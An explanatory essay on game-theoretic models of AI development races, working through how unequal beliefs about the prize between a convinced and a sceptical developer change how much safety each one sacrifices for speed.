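# Whether Unequal Beliefs About the Prize Make an AI Race More or Less Safe

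## A race in which safety costs speed

In an AI race, several developers, which may be companies or states, each try to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. A developer can often go faster by taking fewer precautions. If its system then goes badly wrong, the harm may fall on everyone, including the developers who took care. A model of an AI race is a way to work out how careful each developer will choose to be, given what it expects the others to do.

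Such models usually assume that every developer wants to win equally badly, but real developers may differ. For example, one company may believe that whoever builds the first such system will control much of the world economy for decades, while another expects a good product and a few profitable years before competitors catch up. A side's *prize* is what it expects to gain from being first with an AI that works safely. The company with the larger prize is the convinced side, and the other is the sceptical side. Does their disagreement make a disaster more or less likely?

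Unequal beliefs about the prize could make the race safer. A company that thinks the prize is small will not run large risks for it, so it may stop competing for first place, and the company that thinks the prize is enormous can then slow down. But unequal beliefs could also make the race more dangerous, because the convinced company may become reckless and lead the sceptical one to take more risks too. Both are plausible, and deciding between them requires specifying exactly what each company can do and what it gets from each outcome.

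### What safety costs, and who pays for a disaster

Safety precautions can slow an AI developer down and use up computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the halt, staff made the research systems more secure and extended the monitoring of models. The monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the report. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, later put off training its next model until at least January 2027. Both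 companies acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. *Corner-cutting* is the opposite trade, in which a developer lowers its safety to gain speed.

Safety can also bring a company benefits that offset some of the lost speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices helped Anthropic, which Amodei runs, to recruit staff, and that other companies then took an interest in the same practices. But Amodei also writes that the company has many times given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A model in which safety always reduces speed accounts for these sacrifices but leaves out the benefits.

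A *shared disaster* is an AI accident that harms every side, whoever caused it. The usual example is a loss of control over a very capable system. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that this threatens the developer and its rival alike. An accident that falls short of ending civilisation could also be a shared disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) mention one that leads to a complete ban on the technology, which would eliminate every firm's prize.

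The shared risk of disaster only partly restrains developers. A developer that is behind has some reason to hope that its rival is careful, and to hesitate before overtaking it with a more dangerous system, but whoever takes a risk bears only part of the loss. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for three competing companies, each of which counts only its own share of the danger it adds and hopes to arrive first. They get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint expected gain, they would take 69 months.

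A developer's best choice therefore depends on what the others do. In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no side would gain by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would gain by leaving alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Two developers who have abandoned their precautions may each wish that both had been careful, but either would lose by being careful alone.

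### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned these ingredients into a small formal model. It began as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The rules are few:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a number drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
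2. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
4. With probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, the AI works. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster.

Only the winner's precautions directly affect the outcome. A losing team's carelessness can do harm only by frightening the winner into being careless too.

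A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI wins and works, 1 − e if a rival's AI wins and works, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. The team's *stake in winning*, e, is how much worse a rival's safe win is for it than its own, as a fraction of how much worse a disaster would be. Armstrong and colleagues call this "enmity", but it need not involve hostility. A firm that expects to lose a market if a rival wins also has a positive e. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins. At e = 0.5, it considers a rival's safe win half as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1, just as bad. Armstrong and colleagues set aside values above 1, which would mean that a team preferred disaster to a rival's safe win.

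Multiplying the chance of success by the payoffs gives a winner with safety level s an expected payoff of s, and each loser (1 − e)s. So the losers also do better when the winner is more careful, unless e = 1.

The range of capability µ needs a word, because it fixes the price of safety. Safety counts against capability one for one, so when µ is large, differences in skill and resources swamp anything a team can gain by skimping. When µ is small, skimping decides the race. Suppose µ = 0.5. The most capable team possible, if it insists on complete safety, has a score of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The least capable team possible beats it with any safety level under 0.5. (Negative scores mean nothing in themselves; only the order counts.)

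*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) classes this as a static model, meaning that each team decides only once. Armstrong and colleagues interpret it as a gradual process in which each team reduces its safety a little, then a little more in response to the others, until no team gains by reducing it further. That stopping point is the equilibrium, and it depends on what the teams know about one another.

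### When everyone knows who is ahead

We first assume that all capabilities are public. The *leader* is the side with more AI capability, the *laggard* is the side with less, and Δ is the capability gap between them. Either side may want the prize more.

If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can get ahead only with a safety level below s − Δ, since it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. It has two options worth considering. It can stay behind, let the leader win, and expect (1 − e)s. Or it can overtake. In that case it should go only just below s − Δ, because any deeper cut adds risk and wins nothing more, and it can expect very nearly s − Δ. Overtaking is the better option when

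s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

This gives the leader a limit. Up to Δ/e it can add precautions and the laggard will still prefer to stay behind. Beyond that, the laggard overtakes. Since a winner's payoff is its own safety level, the leader goes right up to the limit:

**leader's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is as large as e or larger.**

The answer is the same for three or more teams if Δ is the gap between the top two, because the teams further back have an even larger gap to close.

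If the gap is 0.2 and the stake in winning is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader cannot do better because of the options open to the laggard.

| Leader's safety | Laggard stays behind | Laggard just overtakes | Laggard prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | stay behind |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | (indifferent) |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | overtake |
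| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | overtake |

In the last row, the leader takes every precaution, which lets the laggard win with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader's payoff is then about 0.4, the same as in equilibrium, but the world would be twice as safe. This arrangement does not last, because the leader would cut its precautions slightly to get back in front, the laggard would respond in the same way, and so on until the safety level fell to 0.4.

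The game also has other equilibria, which Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss, in which both teams are even less careful. If the laggard sets its safety so low that the leader would lose by being more careful, the leader has to keep its own safety low too. These equilibria rely on the laggard threatening to win a race it would rather lose, and Δ/e is the solution that does not.

Under this formula, the leader's safety falls to zero as the gap does, so two exactly matched teams with any stake in winning, however small, take no precautions at all. This is largely due to the rule that the highest score wins for certain, which means a tiny amount of extra speed can decide who gets the whole prize. Roussel and colleagues drop that rule in a related model of two states. With their lower setting for technological uncertainty, a leader with a gap of 0.2 wins about 88% of the time when both states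 are equally careful, and a small advantage only somewhat improves the chance of winning.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Now suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what money and talent they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would solve it. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n.

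Let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay put.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The narrower the range of capabilities, the more likely it is that a small push changes the order. (The number of teams drops out here, which is a convenient property of drawing capabilities evenly from a range.)
- Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es. So the push brings an expected gain of εes/µ.
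- The push also makes the team's own AI more dangerous by ε. This matters to it only if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal. If the gain were larger every team would cut further, and if the loss were larger every team would add precautions. Setting es/µ equal to 1/n gives

**every team's safety = µ/(en), or 1 if µ is as large as en or larger.**

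With two teams, a capability range of 0.5 and a stake of 0.5, safety is 0.5/(0.5 × 2) = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same range and stake, safety falls to 0.2. A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from the danger it adds, but a small gain in speed benefits it as much as it would with two teams.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude, to their own surprise, that teams which know more about each other can be more dangerous. When two capabilities come at random from a range 0.5 wide, the average gap between them is a third of the range, about 0.17. If the teams can see that gap, the leader's average safety is 0.17/0.5, or about 0.33, and the chance of disaster is 67%. If they know neither capability, the chance is 50%. Armstrong and colleagues also solve a third case, in which each team knows only its own capability.

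### One stake for everyone

Both formulas divide by the stake in winning, e, so halving e doubles safety until safety reaches its maximum of 1. Bova and colleagues therefore propose that firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, so that winning and losing differ by less. Suppose that the winner gives away half, and that each firm regards money going to those causes as 20% as bad as a disaster. By their formula, the effective stake falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. With the gap of 0.2 from the earlier example and public capabilities, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Since changing the stake can raise safety this much, it matters a great deal which team's stake the formula uses.

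Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same e towards every other team, though a footnote lists "different levels of enmity between different teams" among possible refinements. Later models have mostly kept the assumption. Bova and colleagues use the same single e, Roussel and colleagues give both states the same advantage from winning, and Fudenberg and Koh have both firms earn profits by the same rule. This simplification is harmless for most purposes, but a convinced company and a sceptical one do not have the same e. With only one e in the model, nobody can tell from Δ/e alone whether the leader's stake or the laggard's holds safety down.

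## What it means for one side to value the prize more

A side's belief about the prize concerns how much its own safe win would be worth. Its stake in winning, e, also depends on how it values a rival's safe win and a disaster. So a company that becomes convinced the prize is enormous does not necessarily have a higher e. To compare a convinced side with a sceptical one, we first have to work out the stake that each side's beliefs imply.

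### From beliefs to a stake

Suppose one side values its present position at zero, its own safe win (the prize) at V, a rival's safe win at L, and a disaster at −D. L is positive if the side expects to benefit from a rival's AI, for example through cheaper medicine, and negative if it expects the rival to ruin or dominate it.

Armstrong and colleagues take e as given, but a formula for it follows from their payoffs. On their scale a side's own safe win is 1, a rival's is 1 − e and a disaster is 0. To get there from V, L and −D, first add D to all three values, which puts disaster at 0. Then divide by V + D, which puts the side's own safe win at 1. Neither step changes any decision, because a side that compares expected payoffs ranks its options in the same order on both scales. A rival's safe win is now (L + D)/(V + D), and since this has to equal 1 − e,

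**e = (V − L)/(V + D).**

Here V − L is the gain over losing, and V + D is the distance down to disaster.

The value e can be read as the largest risk of disaster that a side would accept to win the race itself rather than see its rival win with perfect safety. To each side, a rival's win with no risk of disaster is worth 1 − e, and its own win at safety level s is worth s. It therefore prefers its own win as long as the risk of disaster, 1 − s, is below e. At e = 0.5, for example, a side would accept a risk of up to 50%.

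| What the side believes | V | L | D | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The prize is larger | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The prize is larger and disaster is worse | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| The prize is larger and a rival's win is better | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The prize is larger and a rival's win is much better | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |

All four changes involve the same increase in the prize, from 1 to 4, but only one of them raises the stake. With public capabilities and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.25 if both sides held the belief in the second row, and rise to 1 if both held the belief in the last row. The last row might describe someone who expects advanced AI to end most disease and poverty no matter who builds it, and who is therefore very enthusiastic about AI but has little reason to race.

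Each further increase in the prize also has less effect on e. With L at 0 and D at 1, raising V from 4 to 16 increases e only from 0.8 to 0.94. However large the prize, e stays below 1 unless the side thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

### Why multiplying every payoff changes nothing

If V, L and D all grow by the same factor, the factor cancels and e does not change. A company that values every outcome ten times as much as its competitor does will therefore behave just like its competitor. It has ten times as much to gain by winning, but it would also lose ten times as much in a disaster, including the larger prize. Its behavior depends on how much better winning is than losing, relative to how much worse a disaster would be.

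The same ratio governs the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which each of two states either pauses for complete safety or races and accepts a 15% risk of disaster. Each state values a safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − W and a disaster at −C, so e = W/(1 + C). All the model's conditions for a state to pause can be rearranged so that W and C appear only in this ratio. If the states are evenly matched and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the model's settings, a state will pause when the other does as long as its e is at most about 0.39. That requires C to be at least 1.6 when W = 1, but only 0.8 when W = 0.7.

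Scaling has no effect in a third model either, though a larger prize does not work in quite the same way there. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, let two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

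(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With x = 0.3, A = 10, B = 6 and c = 1, the left side is 0.8, which is less than c, so the two countries can both hold to the normal pace. Doubling A, B and c gives 1.6 against 2, so they still can. Raising A alone to 12 gives 1.2 against 1, and both accelerate. Adding 2 to both A and B has no effect, because the cost c is subtracted from whatever a country has won and the winner still keeps A. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding the same amount to V and L lowers e, because a disaster leaves no prize to keep and a larger prize therefore gives its owner a reason to be careful. Abraham and colleagues mention a link between the reward and the cost as a possible extension.

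Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the race. In the model, each side chooses between deploying its system and letting the rival deploy first. Either system would fail with the same probability and harm both sides equally, so the expected harm is the same under both options and cancels out. Suppose that deployment costs 1, succeeds half the time and leaves the loser with nothing. Each side then wants to go first if the prize is worth more than 2, whether the loss from a disaster would be 10 or 10,000.

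The algebra is right, but it assumes that holding back doesn't make a disaster less likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the side that is behind can overtake only by accepting more risk than the leader does, and that extra risk matters more to it when a disaster would be worse. The harm from a disaster restrains a side to the extent that the side's own choice changes the chance of one.

A prize expected later is worth less today, so Abraham and colleagues define A as a present value. Two companies that agree about everything except when the prize will arrive can therefore have different values of V.

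### Disagreements that look alike

At the starting values of V = 1, L = 0 and D = 1, a side's stake e is 0.5. The stake rises to 0.8 if the side believes that the prize is worth more (V = 4), that a rival's win would be harmful (L = −0.6), or that a disaster would be fairly mild (D = 0.25). The side would behave identically in the race in all three cases.

Much of the public argument for racing is about L. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that both Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries being first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought on most tasks. They also quote the stronger claim that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Someone who believes this has a stake close to 1 even if the profits from AI are modest. Forecasts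 of lower profits will not make them much more careful, but a credible promise about how the winner would treat the loser might.

The stake, e, does not include disagreement over how *likely* a disaster is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team agrees that a safety level of 0.4 leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Suppose instead that both sides believe the chance is a tenth lower at every safety level, which makes it 54% at 0.4. With a stake of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, repeating the laggard's comparison gives a leader's safety of 0.29 instead of 0.4, because at that level the laggard values staying behind and overtaking equally, at 0.18. Under the original beliefs, a stake of 0.69 would have had the same effect. So a fairly small difference of opinion about the danger can look from outside like a much greater desire to win. A side may also believe that its own AI would be safer than its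 rival's, which is a separate kind of disagreement.

Overconfidence can also be mistaken for valuing the prize more. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) study contestants who overestimate how much their own effort improves their chances. More overconfidence raises effort when overconfidence is low relative to the number of contestants, and lowers effort when it is high. A company's confidence that it can win is therefore weak evidence of how much it values the prize, or even of how hard it will try.

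### Different values and mistaken beliefs

A side may have a large V because it cares more about winning, because it has made a bad forecast, or because it would in fact gain more. For example, a company that already has a billion users can expect to earn more from the same system than a company with none. The side behaves the same way in each case, because it acts on the V it believes in.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares a trade based on different tastes with a bet based on different beliefs. Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they trade fruit. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, so they bet. The two exchanges are mathematically identical, and all four people expect to be better off. But Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil, whereas a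 preference for apples cannot be mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that an exchange both parties want is less clearly good if no single belief could make both of them want it.

If both sides act on V = 4, L = 0 and D = 1, with a capability gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and expects a payoff of 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25. If the prize really is worth 4 to the leader, the gamble is worthwhile by its own standards, though perhaps not by anyone else's. If the prize is really worth 1, the true expected payoff is 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5, and the leader would have done better to stay where it was. The chance of disaster is 75% whether the leader values the prize highly or overestimates it. The difference matters to anyone trying to reduce that chance, because better information may correct a forecast but will not change what a side values.

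Mistaken beliefs also weaken the argument that a race must be acceptable if all the racers choose it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to a duel that either could call off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he puts his own chance of winning above 5/6. They cannot both be right, so their agreement gives society no good reason to prefer the duel. Two AI companies that reject a joint pause because each is sure it will win are in a similar position, except that a disaster would also kill bystanders.

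### Three ways to make stakes unequal

Like the other modellers of AI races, Abraham and colleagues treat both sides alike, but they list unequal payoffs and differing perceptions as separate topics for later work. Roussel and colleagues also leave for later work unequal beliefs about how harmful a disaster would be. Economists have studied contests with unequal prizes for much longer, and their results also apply to unequal beliefs, as long as each side knows what the other believes.

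Even with a complete model, "do unequal stakes make the race safer?" has no answer until we say what we are comparing them with. Suppose one side's stake is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2. We could have reached this race in three ways:

- **Lowering one side's stake.** Both stakes were 0.8, and one side lost interest.
- **Raising one side's stake.** Both were 0.2, and one side became convinced that the prize was large.
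- **Spreading the stakes around the same average.** Both were 0.5, and one rose by as much as the other fell. This is the *equal-average comparison*.

With public capabilities and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25 when both stakes are 0.8, 0.4 when both are 0.5, and 1 when both are 0.2. If a race with stakes of 0.8 and 0.2 has a safety level between 0.25 and 1, it is at least as safe as the race where both stakes are 0.8 and no safer than the one where both are 0.2. Both results could be due to the change in the average stake. Only the comparison with the race where both stakes are 0.5 isolates the effect of the disagreement, because the average is the same. The other two comparisons are still useful because they correspond to real events, such as a company changing its mind about the prize while its rival does not.

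A simple contest with no risk of disaster shows how much the choice matters. Two sides put in effort, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total. In the standard solution, total effort equals the product of the two prizes divided by their sum, and each side's effort is proportional to its own prize.

| Prizes | Keener side's effort | Other side's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
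| 5 and 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 8 and 5 | 1.89 | 1.18 | 3.08 |
| 5 and 2 | 1.02 | 0.41 | 1.43 |
| 8 and 2 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 |

If both sides value the prize at 5, raising either value increases total effort and lowering either reduces it. Changing the values to 8 and 2 also reduces total effort, but the side with the higher value tries slightly harder than before. If effort stood for corner-cutting, whether this change was an improvement would depend on who won. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, analyses a more general version and finds that a larger prize for the underdog makes both sides try harder, while a larger prize for the favourite makes the favourite try harder and the underdog less hard.

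In an AI race, we should hold the average stake fixed, not the average prize. With L = 0 and D = 1, two prizes of 4 give both sides a stake of 0.8. Prizes of 7 and 1 have the same average, but they give stakes of 0.875 and 0.5, which average 0.69. A race with the unequal prizes might be safer just because the sides have less at stake on average.

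## Why a leader can slow down when its rival wants the prize less

The argument that a sceptical rival lets the leader be careful is stronger than it may sound. In several models, the convinced side's enthusiasm for the prize has no effect on how fast that side goes.

### The laggard's stake sets the limit

Armstrong and colleagues solve their model only for equal stakes. The extension below to unequal stakes uses their payoffs and method, but they did not publish it. In this extension, e₁ is the leader's stake, e₂ is the laggard's, and everyone again knows both capabilities.

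The laggard decides whether to overtake just as it did with equal stakes, and only its own stake enters the comparison. It stays behind as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e₂, and the leader goes right up to that limit:

**leader's safety = Δ/e₂, or 1 if Δ is as large as e₂ or larger.**

With a gap Δ of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 if the laggard's stake is 1, 0.6 if it is 0.5, and 1 if it is 0.3. The leader's own stake, e₁, does not affect its choice, because it prefers to win whatever its stake. Winning at safety level s gives it a payoff of s, whereas losing would give it at most s − Δ, even if it did not care who won.

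The leader can be completely safe even when the laggard puts some value on the prize. Suppose the laggard values a rival's safe win at 0, a disaster at −1, and the prize at about 0.43. Its stake is then 0.3. So with a gap of 0.3, the leader can be completely safe if the laggard has at least about 2.3 times as much to lose in a disaster as to gain by winning.

We can now also solve the race with stakes of 0.8 and 0.2 and a gap of 0.2. If the sceptical side is behind, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.2 = 1. With both stakes at 0.5 it was only 0.4, and since the average stake is the same, the disagreement alone accounts for the improvement. (All of this assumes that the convinced side is ahead.)

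As with equal stakes, Δ/e₂ is only the safest of several equilibria. Suppose the gap is 0.3, the laggard's stake is 0.5, and the laggard has set its safety at 0.1. The leader can win with any safety level up to 0.4, so it chooses 0.4, although the laggard would have accepted losing to a leader at 0.6. This is also an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning there is one at every leader safety level from Δ to Δ/e₂. A more sceptical laggard raises the top of this range but leaves the bottom at 0.3. The top is the natural outcome if both sides start careful and cut their precautions a little at a time, as Armstrong and colleagues imagine, because the cutting stops as soon as the laggard no longer wants to continue. If both sides start careless, the laggard has no direct reason to become more careful, since it is losing and its own precautions make no difference.

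If the leader has several rivals, one sceptical rival does not guarantee that it can slow down. Each rival limits how safe the leader can be without being overtaken. The limit is the rival's distance behind the leader divided by its stake, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose the second team is 0.3 behind with a stake of 0.3, and the third is 0.4 behind with a stake of 0.8. The second team would let the leader be completely safe (0.3/0.3 = 1), but the third would overtake if the leader's safety rose above 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the leader stays at 0.5.

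### A contest in which the highest effort always wins

A keener opponent also has a discouraging effect in the all-pay auction, a much older economic model that doesn't include disasters. Two sides put in effort, the one that puts in more wins the prize, and neither gets its effort back. Arye Hillman and John Riley analysed it with unequal prizes in 1989, and Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries worked out the full set of equilibria in 1996.

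Let V₁ be the convinced side's prize and V₂ the sceptical side's smaller one. If either side always put in the same effort, the other could put in slightly more, or nothing if winning would take more effort than the prize was worth, so both have to be unpredictable. The sceptical side never puts in more than V₂, so the convinced side never needs to either. In equilibrium, the convinced side picks its effort at random between 0 and V₂, with every value equally likely, so its average is V₂/2. The sceptical side puts in nothing with probability 1 − V₂/V₁ and otherwise picks the same way, so its average is V₂²/(2V₁).

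| Prizes | Convinced side's average effort | Sceptical side's average effort | Total | Winner's average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 20 and 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5.83 |
| 10 and 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| 15 and 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 3.33 | 2.78 |

If each side's prize is worth 10 and one side's prize doubles, that side tries no harder, and its opponent's average effort falls by half. If one side's prize instead falls to 5, both sides try less, and total effort falls by more than 60%. Prizes of 15 and 5 have the same average as two prizes of 10, but they produce only a third of the effort.

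If effort stands for corner-cutting, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster, the last column is the relevant measure of risk. It also falls, though by less than the total when only one prize rises. With prizes of 20 and 10, the sceptical side still competes half the time and wins a quarter of the time.

These results depend on the rule that the highest effort always wins. In the previous section's contest, where a side's chance of winning was its share of the total effort, raising one side's prize from 5 to 8 increased total effort. Also, effort in an auction burdens only the side that makes it, whereas corner-cutting in an AI race endangers everyone.

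### When waiting makes AI safer

So far each side has made a single choice about how careful to be. In Tan's model, two sides each choose when to launch an AI system. The longer they spend on safety research beforehand, the higher the chance π that the system works. This chance starts at zero and rises with time t as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. Launching costs I. The first side to launch gets the prize V if its system works, and both sides lose D if there is a disaster.

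A disaster would hurt a side equally whoever launched, so the harm doesn't affect its decision, as explained in the previous section. A side that thinks its rival is about to launch therefore does better to launch first as soon as πV exceeds I. Both sides would prefer that everyone waited, but neither can make the other wait.

Suppose that launching costs 10 and both sides value the prize at 100. Launching becomes attractive once π, the chance that a launch is safe, reaches 10%, so a side launches then, with a 90% chance of disaster. If each side loses 50 in a disaster, the side that launches expects 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 − 10 = −45. Tan calls the conditions in which sides launch despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". The region grows as D, the loss from disaster, increases, because a higher D lowers the expected payoff from launching without delaying the launch.

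Tan gives both sides the same prize, but the same comparison works for unequal prizes. If the rival values the prize at only 20, it will not want to launch first until π × 20 exceeds 10, which means a 50% chance of success. The convinced side would be willing to launch at 10% if it had to, but its rival is not about to launch first, so it gains by waiting. At 50% it expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 15, compared with −45 at 10%. It therefore waits until just before its rival would be willing to launch.

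The chance of success at launch is therefore I divided by the *sceptical* side's prize. Two sides that both valued the prize at 60, the average of 100 and 20, would launch at a 17% chance of success. If λ is 0.1 per year, it takes about one year of research to reach 10% and about seven to reach 50%.

This works only if the convinced side is patient. Tan's comparison leaves out any loss from delay. If a prize next year is worth less than a prize now, a side with a larger prize loses more with each month it waits, and may go before it has to. The convinced side must also know that its rival is sceptical, and the rival must not believe that its own system would be safer, since that would give it a reason to go first even for a small prize.

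Tan describes a similar easing of pressure when reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be technically unable to deploy for a long time. The leader can then ignore the competition and judge the launch on its merits. But a side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything if it learns that its rival is about to launch. A sceptical side has less to lose, and it may also have its own reason to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that some firms delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments.

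### What the winner does once its rival gives up

In a longer race the sides can watch each other's progress and give up along the way. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, study two players who race to a finishing line for a prize they cannot divide. They find that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Which player wins depends on how much each values the prize, as well as on their patience, efficiency and distance from the line.

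*Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004), a textbook chapter, shows why a leader can slow down, using a small example in which two players take turns moving toward a finish line. On each turn a player may stay put, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4, so hurrying is wasteful. Both value the prize at between 6 and 7. If both start four steps from the finish line, the first mover takes a double step, the other gives up at once, and the winner covers the remaining distance in single steps.

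Osborne sets an exercise in which one player values the prize at only 4 to 5. Working backwards from the finishing line, we find that from four steps away the keener player now wins no matter who moves first, and never takes a double step. The sceptical player could get into a winning position only by hurrying, at a total cost of 6, which is more than the prize is worth to it, so the keener player need not hurry and spends 4 instead of 6.

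Two features of the example make it less reassuring. If both players are only two steps from the finish line, whoever moves first takes a double step and wins, even if it is the sceptical player, because a double step costs 4, which is less than its prize. So a sceptical rival may slow the race early on but not at the end. The slow winner also needs to be able to hurry. Its rival stays out because it knows that any move would provoke a double step, and Osborne points out that a limit on the winner's spending can change the outcome even if the winner would never have reached that limit. If an AI company slowed down by giving up its spare computing power, its rival might return to the race.

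A rival that is behind does not always give up. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny head start can deter rivals if a firm that is behind cannot jump into the lead, but competition continues if it can. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where progress depends partly on luck, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. AI research involves a good deal of luck, so a leader would be unwise to treat a rival as beaten just because it is behind.

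A leader that is free to set its own pace may still choose a dangerous one. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep improving their technology until they stop for good, with the rate of disasters depending on the more advanced technology. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, development always ends between the point where a monopolist would stop and the point where a firm level with its rival would stop. In one version of their example, the monopolist stops at a disaster rate of about 0.43 and the level firms at 0.80. Even the monopolist keeps going as long as the extra profit is worth the extra danger to itself.

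For three competing labs, Gan compares the probability of catastrophe in a race with the probability under a common rule, and calculates how much of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. If the probability at full speed is 75%, removing the contest closes more than 90% of the difference, even though each lab still ignores most of the harm it may do to the others. If the probability at full speed is 25%, removing the contest closes 69%. These shares are smaller if the labs start counting the harm to everyone before the contest is removed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in the first case and 44% in the second.

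The race ends only if everybody leaves it. Gan finds that when one of three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the other two slow only part of the way to it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. This suggests that a sceptical company does some good by leaving the race, particularly if its staff and computing power do not go to a keener one.

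### When the leader's own stake matters

The leader's stake dropped out of the first solution because the two sides respond to each other until neither wants to change. If the leader has to choose its safety level first, in public, and cannot change it later, its own stake matters again. (This too is an extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model.)

Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the laggard's stake is 1. To win, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.3, which gives it a payoff of 0.3. If it instead commits to complete safety, the laggard overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.7, and the leader's expected payoff is (1 − e₁) × 0.7, where e₁ is its stake. This is more than 0.3 if e₁ is below about 0.57. Such a leader would rather be overtaken, because the laggard can then win with more than twice the safety level the leader could have won with, which reduces the chance of disaster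 from 70% to 30%.

A convinced leader would not step aside, because with a stake of 0.8 it would expect only 0.14 from doing so. The reassuring result for a convinced leader and a sceptical laggard therefore still holds when the order of moves changes.

The difference is even greater if the laggard can commit first. The leader can always answer with a safety level 0.3 higher and still stay ahead, so the laggard cannot win and can only influence how safe the leader will be. Unless its stake is 1, the laggard wants the leader to be safe, so it does best by binding itself to a safety level of 0.7 or more, because the leader then takes every precaution. Even a fairly convinced laggard would want to do this, but it is hard to make the commitment visible and difficult to reverse.

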